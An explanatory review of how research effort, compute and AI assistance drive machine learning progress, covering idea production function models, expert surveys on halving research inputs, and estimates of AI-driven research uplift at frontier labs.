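# Returns to machine learning research effort: what researchers judge and what the data show

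## The question and the economic model behind it

The returns to research effort in machine learning are the improvements in AI that result from putting more work into finding better methods. That work takes researchers' time. It also takes computing power ("compute"), because researchers test most new ideas by training models with them. For example, how much less capable would AI be now if AI labs had employed half as many researchers for the past ten years?

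With half as many researchers, AI systems would not obviously be half as capable. Some of the missing researchers would only have found what a colleague found a month later, and others would have spent their time waiting for chips. But research in 2019 could not have used ideas that nobody had in 2018.

One way to answer the question is to ask people who know the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. The other way is to write down an equation that links research to progress and fit it to the record of staff, compute and algorithms, as economists do. Both methods have weaknesses. Researchers who imagine a much smaller field have not worked in one recently, if ever. And because staff, chips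 and ideas all grew together in the only history we have, it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed.

The answer matters more once AI systems can do research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which the share of its research and development work that AI did on its own, with people supervising only in broad outline, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but a lab can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once. If extra research effort brings large gains, better AI does more research, which produces still better AI, on the chips the lab already owns. If the gains are small, this process gradually stops.

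### Elasticity and the idea production function

Economists measure this kind of responsiveness with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Suppose a lab's output of useful findings has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to its staff. Then 1% more staff brings 0.5% more findings. Over large changes the percentages compound, so doubling the staff multiplies findings by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and halving it multiplies them by about 0.71, a loss of 29%. With an elasticity of 1, halving the staff would halve the findings.

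Economic models of AI research usually measure its output as algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. When a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, A doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

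The equation that links research to A comes from the study of economic growth. In the best-known model of the early 1990s, Paul Romer's, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so an economy that doubles its researchers doubles its growth rate for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this "scale effect" is inconsistent with the history of industrialized economies, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. In the form that AI researchers now use, it reads

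dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises. θ is a constant that sets the units. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute (the computing power used for research runs rather than the final training of a released model). The exponent λ is the elasticity of discovery to current effort. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains λ by duplication. Twice as many people may find less than twice as much because some of them find the same things.

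The last term, A^(1−β), represents the influence of past discoveries on new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, θ·R^λ·A^(−β). The exponent β measures the depletion of ideas, or how much harder proportional improvements become as algorithms get better. If β = 0, there is no depletion, and a constant research staff can keep A growing at a constant rate forever, as in Romer's model. If β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still increase the absolute gains from a given effort, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate, and when β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink as A rises.

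*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked at industries, products and firms and found that β is almost always above zero in practice. Research effort rises steeply while growth per researcher falls. In the best-known case, computer chips, doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

A fast fall in research productivity does not by itself mean a high β, though. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) obtain β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, so β is only 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and research productivity fell by about 5%, which puts β above 3. Chip research became unproductive so quickly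 because companies poured so many people into it, and the ideas themselves ran down more slowly than in any other field in the study where β was positive. (The one exception to the general pattern is cotton, where research productivity rose on one of two measures.)

### Today's response, the lasting response and substitution

Three quantities in this literature are easy to confuse, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from comparing one with another.

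The elasticity λ describes the immediate effect of research effort on the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5 and a lab doubles its whole research effort, both staff and experiment compute, discoveries at once start arriving 41% faster.

If the doubling lasts, algorithmic efficiency eventually settles at 2^r times the level it would otherwise have had, where r = λ/β is the return to research. Two labs with λ = 0.5 see the same initial effect, but their long-run gains differ if their values of β differ. With β = 0.25, r is 2 and efficiency ends up four times as high. With β = 1, r is 0.5 and efficiency ends up only 1.41 times as high.

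Economists usually derive r from balanced growth, a state in which every quantity grows at its own constant rate. The growth rate of A stays constant when the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). This requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of A, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. If effort doubles every twelve months and efficiency every eight, r is 1.5. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method, suitable for rough estimates. Its advantage is that it needs no value for λ. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, which for the US economy gives β = 3.4 and r of about 0.29. When they use λ = 0.75 instead, the measured fall in research productivity shrinks from 5.3% to 4.1% a year. β also falls, to about 2.6, and r is unchanged.

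The opening question can now serve as a worked example. Suppose that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both double every year, with λ = β = 0.5 and so r = 1. Now halve all research effort for ten years. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation exactly, and their solution gives the following:

- On the first day, discoveries arrive 29% more slowly.
- After ten years, algorithmic efficiency has risen about 525-fold instead of 1,024-fold, so it is 49% lower.
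- The smaller field is a little under one year behind.

All three are correct answers to "how much less progress?". The delay is short because effort doubles every year in this example, so a field with half the effort roughly matches the real field one year earlier. It also has easier ideas left to find. Two people who answer "29% less" and "one year" may therefore hold the same view of research.

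The lasting response arrives sooner when β is larger and when the field moves faster. Jones calculates how long a growth rate takes to return halfway to its long-run value after a disturbance. For an economy that starts at 2% growth and has a long-run rate of 1%, this takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. In the example above, where A doubles every year, the same formula gives two and a half years, so over ten years r matters more than λ in such a field.

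The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily research labor can replace experiment compute inside R. If a lab hires ten times as many researchers but buys no chips, the new researchers might design cleverer and smaller experiments, in which case σ is high, or they might queue for the same machines, in which case σ is low. In a standard formula that gives labor and compute equal weight, the tenfold increase in staff multiplies research effort by 4.3 if σ is 2, by 3.2 if σ is 1, and by 1.8 if σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much R can grow. At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers could only double R.

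This also matters for the opening question, because halving the number of researchers is not the same as halving R. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, as a cheap substitute for experiments that would give teams random amounts of each. Economists could then also use judgments to estimate the numbers in their equation.

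The letters differ from source to source, and the same letter can stand for different things.

| Quantity | Equation above | Jones | Bloom and colleagues | Erdil and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | R | R | S | I | R |
| Elasticity to current effort | λ | λ | 1 in the main results | λ | ε of dA/dt to R |
| Depletion of ideas | β | β, or 1 − φ | β | β | 1 minus ε of dA/dt to A |
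| Return to research | r | λ/β | 1/β | r | ratio of the two entries above |

The worst trap is σ. In Jones it stands for the strength with which ideas raise output and has no connection with substitution.

### Growth accounting and effective compute

The equation requires a history of A, which nobody observes directly. Economists had the same problem with productivity and solved it with growth accounting, which splits growth in an output into the parts contributed by each input and an unexplained remainder. To find the remainder, they multiply each input's growth by its elasticity and subtract the sum from the growth of the output.

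Jones breaks down growth in US income per person since the 1950s, which averaged about 2% a year. More schooling accounts for 0.5 percentage points and a larger share of people in work for 0.2, which leaves 1.3 for productivity. Jones splits the productivity figure into 0.3 points for a better allocation of talent and other resources, 0.7 for the rising share of people who do research and 0.3 for population growth. The allocation figure is uncertain. Jones attributes the rest of productivity growth to research, so any error in the allocation figure causes an equal error in the estimate of research's contribution.

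In AI, the subtraction uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab that trains with four times the compute, on algorithms three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. Analysts estimate how much of the improvement in capabilities the growth in training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The remainder therefore also includes anything else that made models better, such as cleaner training data, unless the analyst counts it separately. Multiplying the two quantities also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider this wrong for recent progress, which has saved a greater proportion in large runs.

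### When AI does the research

Software-only acceleration means AI progress that speeds up because AI improves its own algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. The simplest condition for it follows from the idea production function. If AI does all the research, the amount of AI labor rises in proportion to A, and nothing else limits research, then A can replace R in the equation, and the growth rate of A becomes θ·A^(λ−β). That rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. The proportionality is an assumption, since A concerns the cost of training a model, while AI labor depends on the cost and quality of running one.

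With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 19% less time than the one before. If the two values are swapped, so that r is 0.5, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and progress continues but keeps slowing. When r = 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time.

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, that the product of three elasticities has to exceed 1. The first is r, the second is the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the third is the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. The simple version sets the product of the last two to 1, which is too high as long as people still do much of the research.

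The other half of the assumption, that nothing else limits research, is at least as strong. Chan and colleagues list limited experiment compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more. Of these, experiment compute is the biggest problem for a software-only acceleration, which by definition adds no chips. If σ is below 1, each further batch of AI researchers raises R by less than the last, and an r above 1 is no longer enough to sustain the acceleration.

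## Asking researchers what half the inputs would have cost

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sent its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to machine learning researchers who had recently published at leading conferences. Most of the survey is about the future, such as when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. But in one group of questions, respondents estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with about half as much of one input. For researcher effort, the median answer was 30% less progress in the 2016 survey and 25% less in the 2022 survey. Both years, this was the lowest figure for any input.

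### The questions and the answers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) contains the original wording. Respondents first read that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise term and that they should give approximate answers about "progress as you naturally conceive of it". Each person then got three of the five questions, picked at random, and answered each with a percentage.

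In four of the questions, respondents imagined half as much researcher effort (500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000), half as much work on making training datasets larger and more available, half as much funding for academic and industrial labs, or half as much progress in algorithms, with new conceptual insights coming half as often. For hardware, they imagined that computing had become only 5 times cheaper over ten years, instead of the actual 20 times. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the price counts the same, a 5-fold fall is about half as large as a 20-fold fall.

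The 2022 medians come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Input | Imagined change over the decade | Answers in 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much | 71 | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware cost | 5-fold fall instead of 20-fold | 64 | 50% | 60% |
| Training data | Half the work on datasets | 71 | 40% | 50% |
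| Funding | Half the budgets | 68 | 40% | 35% |
| Algorithms | Half the progress | 59 | 50% | 50% |

The 2016 column rests on few people. The five questions drew 333 answers, and at three per person that is about 111 respondents.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) charts the medians, means and ranges of the 2023 answers but does not print the values. Respondents again judged that a slower fall in hardware costs would have reduced progress the most. They thought researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest effects, although in 2022 algorithms had tied with data for second place. Grace and colleagues concluded that respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and that views on each ranged widely.

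AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth survey, which covered the pace of AI progress and the nature and impacts of advanced systems. AI Impacts reuses nearly all of its questions from one survey to the next, so the 2024 respondents probably answered the halving questions too.

The medians for 2016 and 2022 fit two expectations. Halving a lab's budget should hurt more than halving its researchers, since the budget also pays for chips and data, and the median for funding is ten points higher than the median for effort in both years. Halving the researchers should hurt less than halving algorithmic progress if some researchers duplicate each other's work, and the medians show this in both years too. The respondents were not all the same for each input, so these patterns describe the group and may not hold for any single respondent.

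### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The first survey had 352 respondents. The second went to about 4,271 authors, and 738 (17%) responded, some only in part. The 2023 survey included authors from six publication venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses (15%) responded. The organizers had first run a pilot that offered $50 to one random group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money responded much more often, so the organizers then extended the offer to everyone.

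Response rates like these are normal for large surveys of specialists, but they can bias the results if the people who reply think differently from the rest. The invitation described the subject vaguely to reduce this risk. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. Most such differences were not clearly related to people's forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive or what effects it would have.

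That is reassuring about the forecasts, but less so about the halving questions. A researcher at a large company has probably seen more of how progress depends on chips, staff and budgets than a doctoral student has, and the survey underrepresents company researchers. The median respondent to the 2023 survey had also worked for only five years in the area of AI they knew longest, so more than half had not been working in their area at the start of the decade they were asked to imagine differently.

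Random assignment makes the questions comparable, since the people who answered about funding differ only by chance from those who answered about data. But chance differences can be large in samples this small. With 71 answers, the sample median can easily fall anywhere between the 38th and 62nd percentiles of the answers the whole population would give, a range that may well cover ten percentage points where opinions vary widely. So neither the fall from 30% to 25% for researcher effort nor the ten-point rises for hardware and data are evidence that researchers changed their minds between 2016 and 2022.

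### Numbers inside the questions

The 2016 questions included example answers. For researcher effort, respondents were instructed to write 50 if they thought progress was linear in the number of researchers, and 20 if they thought only 20% of progress would have been lost. For hardware, the corresponding numbers were 75 and 20. The other three questions gave only the example of 20.

People who have just read a number tend to give answers close to it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. It may have affected two of the medians. The median for effort was 30, close to the midpoint between 20 and 50, which is 35. The median for hardware was 50, close to the midpoint between 20 and 75, which is 47.5. But the other three medians were 40, 40 and 50, at least twice the only number that respondents had seen, so anchoring cannot have been the main influence on all five.

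AI Impacts quotes the 2022 questions without the examples. If the questionnaire also left them out, comparing the two years gives a rough test of anchoring. The medians for effort and hardware moved away from the midpoints, to 25% and 60%, but these shifts could be due to chance. At most, the comparison rules out a very strong effect of the examples.

The example for effort gave every respondent in 2016 the proportional answer, 50, but at least half of them still answered 30 or less. Those researchers did not think that half as many people would have made half the progress.

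### Less of what?

A 30% loss is much harder to interpret, because AI Impacts let respondents decide what they were measuring. In the worked example of the previous section, the field with half the research effort ended the decade with efficiency 49% lower but only about one year behind. A researcher who agreed with every number in that example could answer 49% by comparing the final efficiency levels, or 10% by comparing the number of doublings (nine instead of ten). The survey medians for researcher effort lie between these two answers.

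The same problem arises in reverse. Suppose someone answers 30. If they meant the final level, efficiency has risen about 717-fold instead of 1,024-fold, and the smaller field is half a year behind. If they were counting doublings, there have been seven instead of ten, so efficiency has risen only 128-fold and the smaller field is three years behind. The same answer can therefore mean delays that differ by a factor of six, and anyone converting the medians into elasticities first has to choose between these readings.

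Many respondents probably had neither in mind. They may have thought of benchmark scores, or a list of famous results, some of which would not have happened yet with half the effort. On a test with a maximum score, halving the effort might make no difference by the end of the decade, because the field would have reached the maximum either way.

The 2016 hardware question included two measures of progress. Its worked example treated progress as proportional to the amount of computing a dollar buys, which gives a loss of 75%. It also included a remark that a 5-fold fall in cost is about half of a 20-fold fall on a log scale. Someone who measures progress in doublings and attributes all of it to cheaper hardware would estimate a loss of 46%. The 2022 median was higher, at 60%, so more than half of the respondents must have measured progress in some other way or believed that cheap computing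 has effects that a simple sum of doublings misses (for example, that some methods do not work below a certain scale).

Another survey question gives weak evidence of what researchers naturally mean by progress. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the main paper on the first survey, 65% of respondents thought that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 11% thought the first half had been faster. Majorities in 2022 and 2023 also said that progress had sped up. Under steady exponential growth, people who count doublings see a constant pace, while people who look at absolute gains see an acceleration. The answers therefore fit a habit of thinking in absolute gains, but they fit equally well with a real acceleration, which both groups would notice.

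### Losses that add up to more than everything

Growth accounting can check whether the answers are consistent with each other. On a log scale, the contributions of different inputs add up to the total. If cheaper hardware, better data and better algorithms together produced all of the decade's progress, halving all three contributions would halve that progress, so the losses from halving each one separately should sum to about 50%. This sum excludes funding and researcher effort because they act mainly through the other three inputs. The three medians sum to 140% in 2016 and 160% in 2022.

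Medians from partly different groups of people need not add up exactly, but that alone doesn't explain a gap this wide. Respondents may see the inputs as complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is low. A new architecture may be worthless without the chips and data to train it, in which case losing any one input also wastes part of the others. Respondents may also have compared final levels instead of doublings. Halving ten doublings turns a 1,024-fold rise into a 32-fold one, which is 97% less when the levels are compared. Or people may overrate the importance of whatever a question draws their attention to. The survey has no question that separates these explanations. A joint question about two inputs, like the one Cunningham and colleagues propose for research managers, would help. If respondents see the inputs as complements, the progress they think would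 be lost by halving both should be less than the sum of their two separate answers.

The medians are therefore not shares of past progress, and the 2022 figures are not evidence that hardware mattered 2.4 times as much as researchers.

The imagined changes also differ in size, which further weakens that comparison. Respondents asked about researcher effort imagine half as much of it throughout the decade. Those asked about hardware imagine prices that start at their real level, but by the end of the decade a dollar buys only a quarter as much computing as it did in reality. The end of the decade probably matters most, because the field's best results come from its newest and largest training runs. So hardware may have come first in 2022 and 2023 partly because respondents were asked to imagine losing more of it.

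The period in the hardware question also became vague. In 2016 it was the last ten years, but the wording reported for 2022 and 2023 is "the last *n* years", while the other four questions still cover a decade. If *n* is more than ten, respondents were comparing losses over unequal periods.

The hardware question concerns only the price of computing. Labs also obtain more compute by spending more money, and respondents were free to imagine them spending even more to make up for the higher prices. The question about researchers does not specify how much compute the researchers would have. If 500 researchers do the work of 1,000, it matters a great deal whether they also get the other 500 people's computers, and respondents had to decide that for themselves.

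Data and algorithms are defined even more loosely. Respondents could imagine half as many datasets or datasets that were "substantially smaller or lower quality", which are different losses. If efficiency actually rose 1,024-fold, or ten doublings, "half as much progress in AI algorithms" might mean a 512-fold rise or only five doublings, which is 32-fold. The algorithms question also reduces a result of research rather than an input to it, as the effort question does. The median of 50% for algorithms is therefore evidence about how far better algorithms make systems more capable, not about the returns to research effort.

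### Misreadings and the effect of wording

Grace and colleagues got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they had expected for all five inputs, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. Taken literally, an answer of 100% to the funding question means that AI would have made no progress in ten years with half the money. A few people may believe that, but it seems more likely that some respondents meant "no difference" and gave the share of progress that would remain instead of the share that would be lost.

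These mistakes are visible only at the extremes. Someone who thinks 30% would be lost but reverses the scale writes 70, which looks like any other answer. The organizers excluded no answers to the halving questions in 2023, since every answer was a valid percentage. A few extreme values barely move a median, but the same mistake made by many people shifts it. Reversed answers would push it toward 50, so the true median for researcher effort might be somewhat lower than the published one.

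Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts gave random groups different versions of a question and found that wording had large effects. In 2016, it asked one group when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than humans, and the median answer was 40 years. It asked others for the probability that machines would do so within 40 years, and their median was 30%, where consistent answers would have given 50%. The gap remained in 2023, when respondents who named a year put the 50% point 17 years ahead and those who named a probability put it 34 years ahead.

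Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast for a 50% chance that machines could do every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The occupation questions came after several questions about particular jobs, and only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know which of these differences, if any, produced the gap.

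The halving questions had only one version, so nobody knows how much their wording affected the answers. Another version could ask how many years later today's systems would have arrived, which would also remove most of the doubt about what respondents were measuring. If wording affected these answers half as much as it affects forecasts, the effect would be larger than the difference between most pairs of medians in the table.

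Survey results can depend on the analysis as well as the questions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examined the analysis of the timeline forecasts. To produce one aggregate date, the organizers fit a probability curve to three answers from each person and then average the curves, and both steps involve choices. The answers about halving inputs are single percentages, so finding their median requires no model. Reanalysis cannot fix their weaknesses, which come from the questions.

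### The case for asking researchers

Grace and colleagues, who run the survey, acknowledge most of these objections. They write that subject experts often forecast poorly, that answers which differ so much cannot all be close to the truth, and that strong effects of wording give reason to doubt even the aggregate figures. They defend expert judgment as one source among several, because AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and so are better placed than most people to make an educated guess. The average of many noisy guesses can also be fairly accurate when the individual guesses are not.

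Averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. If most respondents overrate whatever input they have just read about, surveying 700 people instead of 70 will not remove that error.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace also argues that governments and companies act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. In support, Grace says that the team sent individual invitations to every author it could reach, offered payment, and held trial runs in which people thought aloud while answering. The excess of 0% and 100% answers suggests that the trial runs did not catch every problem with the halving questions.

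Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions of AI progress with 18 months of results. AI experts did better than "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events, but both groups expected slower progress than there was. This is modest support for asking researchers, though it doesn't apply directly to the halving questions, because a person can misjudge the speed of a field and still know what drives it, or the other way round. The halving answers can't be tested in this way, since nobody can observe the past decade with half the researchers.

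Grace's argument is also weaker for these questions than for forecasts of human-level AI. The *FAQ* accepts that trustworthy quantitative models are better than guesses, and offers the survey for cases where there are none. But researchers have modeled the effect of research effort on progress quantitatively, using decades of data on algorithms, staff and compute. The weight that the survey answers deserve therefore depends partly on how trustworthy those models are.

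## Asking people close to the work about compute limits and speed-ups

The halving questions left many details to the respondents. Several organizations have since asked people closer to the work narrower questions. Some questions describe an imagined company and specify how much labor and compute it has. Others concern how much AI tools already speed up research.

### Nine hundred times the labor

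In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee of their company. Each copy would be as skilled as the original but think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much research labor. Its computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at the rate of recent years, and it would also have enough chips to run the copies. The research organization Forethought published the answers in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

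The interviewees first picked a project they had worked on that lasted at least a month, and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how soon the company would make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years, though some answered for other periods.

| Researcher | Past project | Progress of the whole company | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5x; 2–2.5x; 3x |
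| 2 | 2–10x | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 8–11x, perhaps much more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10x; 2.5–3.3x |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3x; 5–10x |

Forethought summarizes this as progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and adds that the researchers were very uncertain. Even the top of that range is far below 900. Most interviewees gave the same reason, that experiments take time to run. The copies would design an experiment, write its code and analyze its results much faster than people do, but the training run would take as long as before. One interviewee said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. Another could list many things to improve, from model architecture to the choice of training data, but testing each change would still need compute.

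If compute matters this much, long stretches of progress should be harder to compress than short ones. A company that makes ten years' progress in three has had only three years' growth in chips, so better algorithms have to make up for the missing seven years of growth. Researcher 4's answers follow this pattern, but those of researchers 1 and 5 show the opposite, perhaps because these two expected the extra labor to help more later on. One of the five thought that a change as big as the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would probably come within 3 to 10 years, and that abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

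The interviewers also asked about ways to get more out of the same computers, and the answers differed widely. Researcher 5 thought that the experimental part of a project would go 5% faster if no experiment ever had a bug, while researchers 3 and 4 thought it would go 2 to 5 times as fast. Researcher 3 believed that allocating staff and machines better could speed up a whole project by a factor of 10 to 100, but researcher 4 thought it hardly mattered.

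Three of the five interviewees expected large gains from running experiments at smaller scales. Small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, so the copies could run many more. But some methods work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve a model as small as GPT-2, so a company that tested ideas only on small models might have rejected it. Other work needs little compute at any scale, such as writing better prompts, fine-tuning finished models for special purposes, or having the copies write training data for their successors.

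These answers are not always consistent. Researcher 5's estimated gains from the four methods the interviewers listed multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet this researcher expected overall progress to go 3 to 10 times as fast. The rest would have to come from faster coding and analysis, or from better ideas.

Forethought found the five through its own contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario also differs from a software-only acceleration because its supply of chips keeps growing and the copies come with their own chips. The same labor would achieve less with a fixed stock. But it would achieve more if the copies could become more skilled than the people they replaced, which the scenario rules out however much progress the company makes.

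### Short of people or short of chips

A much larger survey seems to contradict the interviews. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States in 2022 whether compute was the main constraint on their work. Most said it was not. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones.

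For their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If the project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also given up projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. While 43% had never rejected a project in the past two years for lack of compute, 76% had at least sometimes changed one for that reason.

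The two groups of researchers have little in common. Of the complete responses to CSET's survey, 67% came from academics and 29% from people in industry, many of them far from the frontier. Forethought's interviewees had all worked at companies that train the most capable models. Within CSET's sample, too, the people who used the most compute worried most about not having enough. CSET's survey also dates from a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't reflect the growth in the size and cost of experiments since then.

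The questions differ even more than the respondents do. Gelles and colleagues asked what people would do with somewhat more money, given their existing staff and machines. Forethought asked what happens after labor has grown 900-fold. If labor and compute are hard to substitute for each other, the first few extra people on a small team may help more than extra chips, and the next thousand may add almost nothing. The budget question also depends on prices. A respondent can prefer one more colleague to the chips the same salary would buy, and still think doubling the chips would help more than doubling the staff.

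When asked about the field as a whole, CSET's respondents answered much more like Forethought's. 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, the highest figure for any factor, and only 32% said the same of more researchers. AI Impacts' respondents also ranked hardware above researchers that year. For the next decade, however, more of CSET's respondents strongly agreed that better algorithms would drive progress (53%) than that compute would (40%).

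### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

Forethought's interviewees took it as given that AI could do all the research, but a forecast also has to allow for the chance that it can't. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

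Both groups thought that growth in physical chips was unlikely to speed up much, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate. Steady chip growth would make the threshold harder to reach. If a third of progress comes from using more training compute, and that part doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve four times as fast for total progress to triple.

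The forecasters then gave probabilities on the assumption that AI had reached certain levels. If AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median more than doubled, but the experts' barely changed. The experts' median could have stayed about the same even if individual estimates changed, since some of the eight may have raised theirs while others lowered them. An expert whose own estimate barely changed would have seen AI's success on such projects as almost no evidence about acceleration, either because they expected that success anyway or because they thought something else, such as compute, would hold progress back.

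Experts and superforecasters changed their forecasts little when they assumed that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained far more skeptical. So the two groups disagree partly about the returns to research labor, that is, about what follows once AI can do the work.

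Eighteen people is a very small sample. Only five of the eight experts had a degree in computer science or a related area, or research experience in machine learning. METR also saw signs that some participants understood the definitions differently, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

The estimates may also be too low. In a later survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and run in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Experts who expected that score about five years too late could be just as wrong about the pace of research, though predicting a benchmark score is different from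 predicting the pace of research.

### How much faster people think they work

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of a researcher or a research organization, and people can estimate it without predicting the future. In late 2024, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, polled four researchers at frontier AI companies. They estimated an uplift of about 1.1x to 1.2x for the whole company.

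Estimates for individuals in 2026 are much higher. From February to April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked in three ways how much more value they produced because of AI. In one version, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. The median answer about speed was 3x.

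AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, because people take on different tasks when some become quicker to do. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Measured by the time the same tasks would have taken, the week's work went 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher would never have made the website by hand, and it may be worth very little to the project. In a small study of its own staff, METR (2026) used records of seven people's work with a coding agent to estimate that they completed the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The author regards these figures as a soft upper bound on true uplift.

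The best-known number comes from the system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had asked its technical staff how productive they were with the model compared with having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about 4x. According to METR, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack, the company's chat system.

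The system card doesn't say what question was asked. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that this matters because the 4x figure could mean different things. It could mean that the company would do equally well if everyone worked four times as fast without AI. It could mean that the company would do equally well with four times as many employees, which is worth less because people have to coordinate and some work can't be split up. Or it could mean that last week's tasks, including all the websites, would have taken four times as long by hand. Redwood Research estimates the first kind of uplift at Anthropic at about 1.55x, with low confidence. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the 4x figure to calculate whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, also think it is very likely too high.

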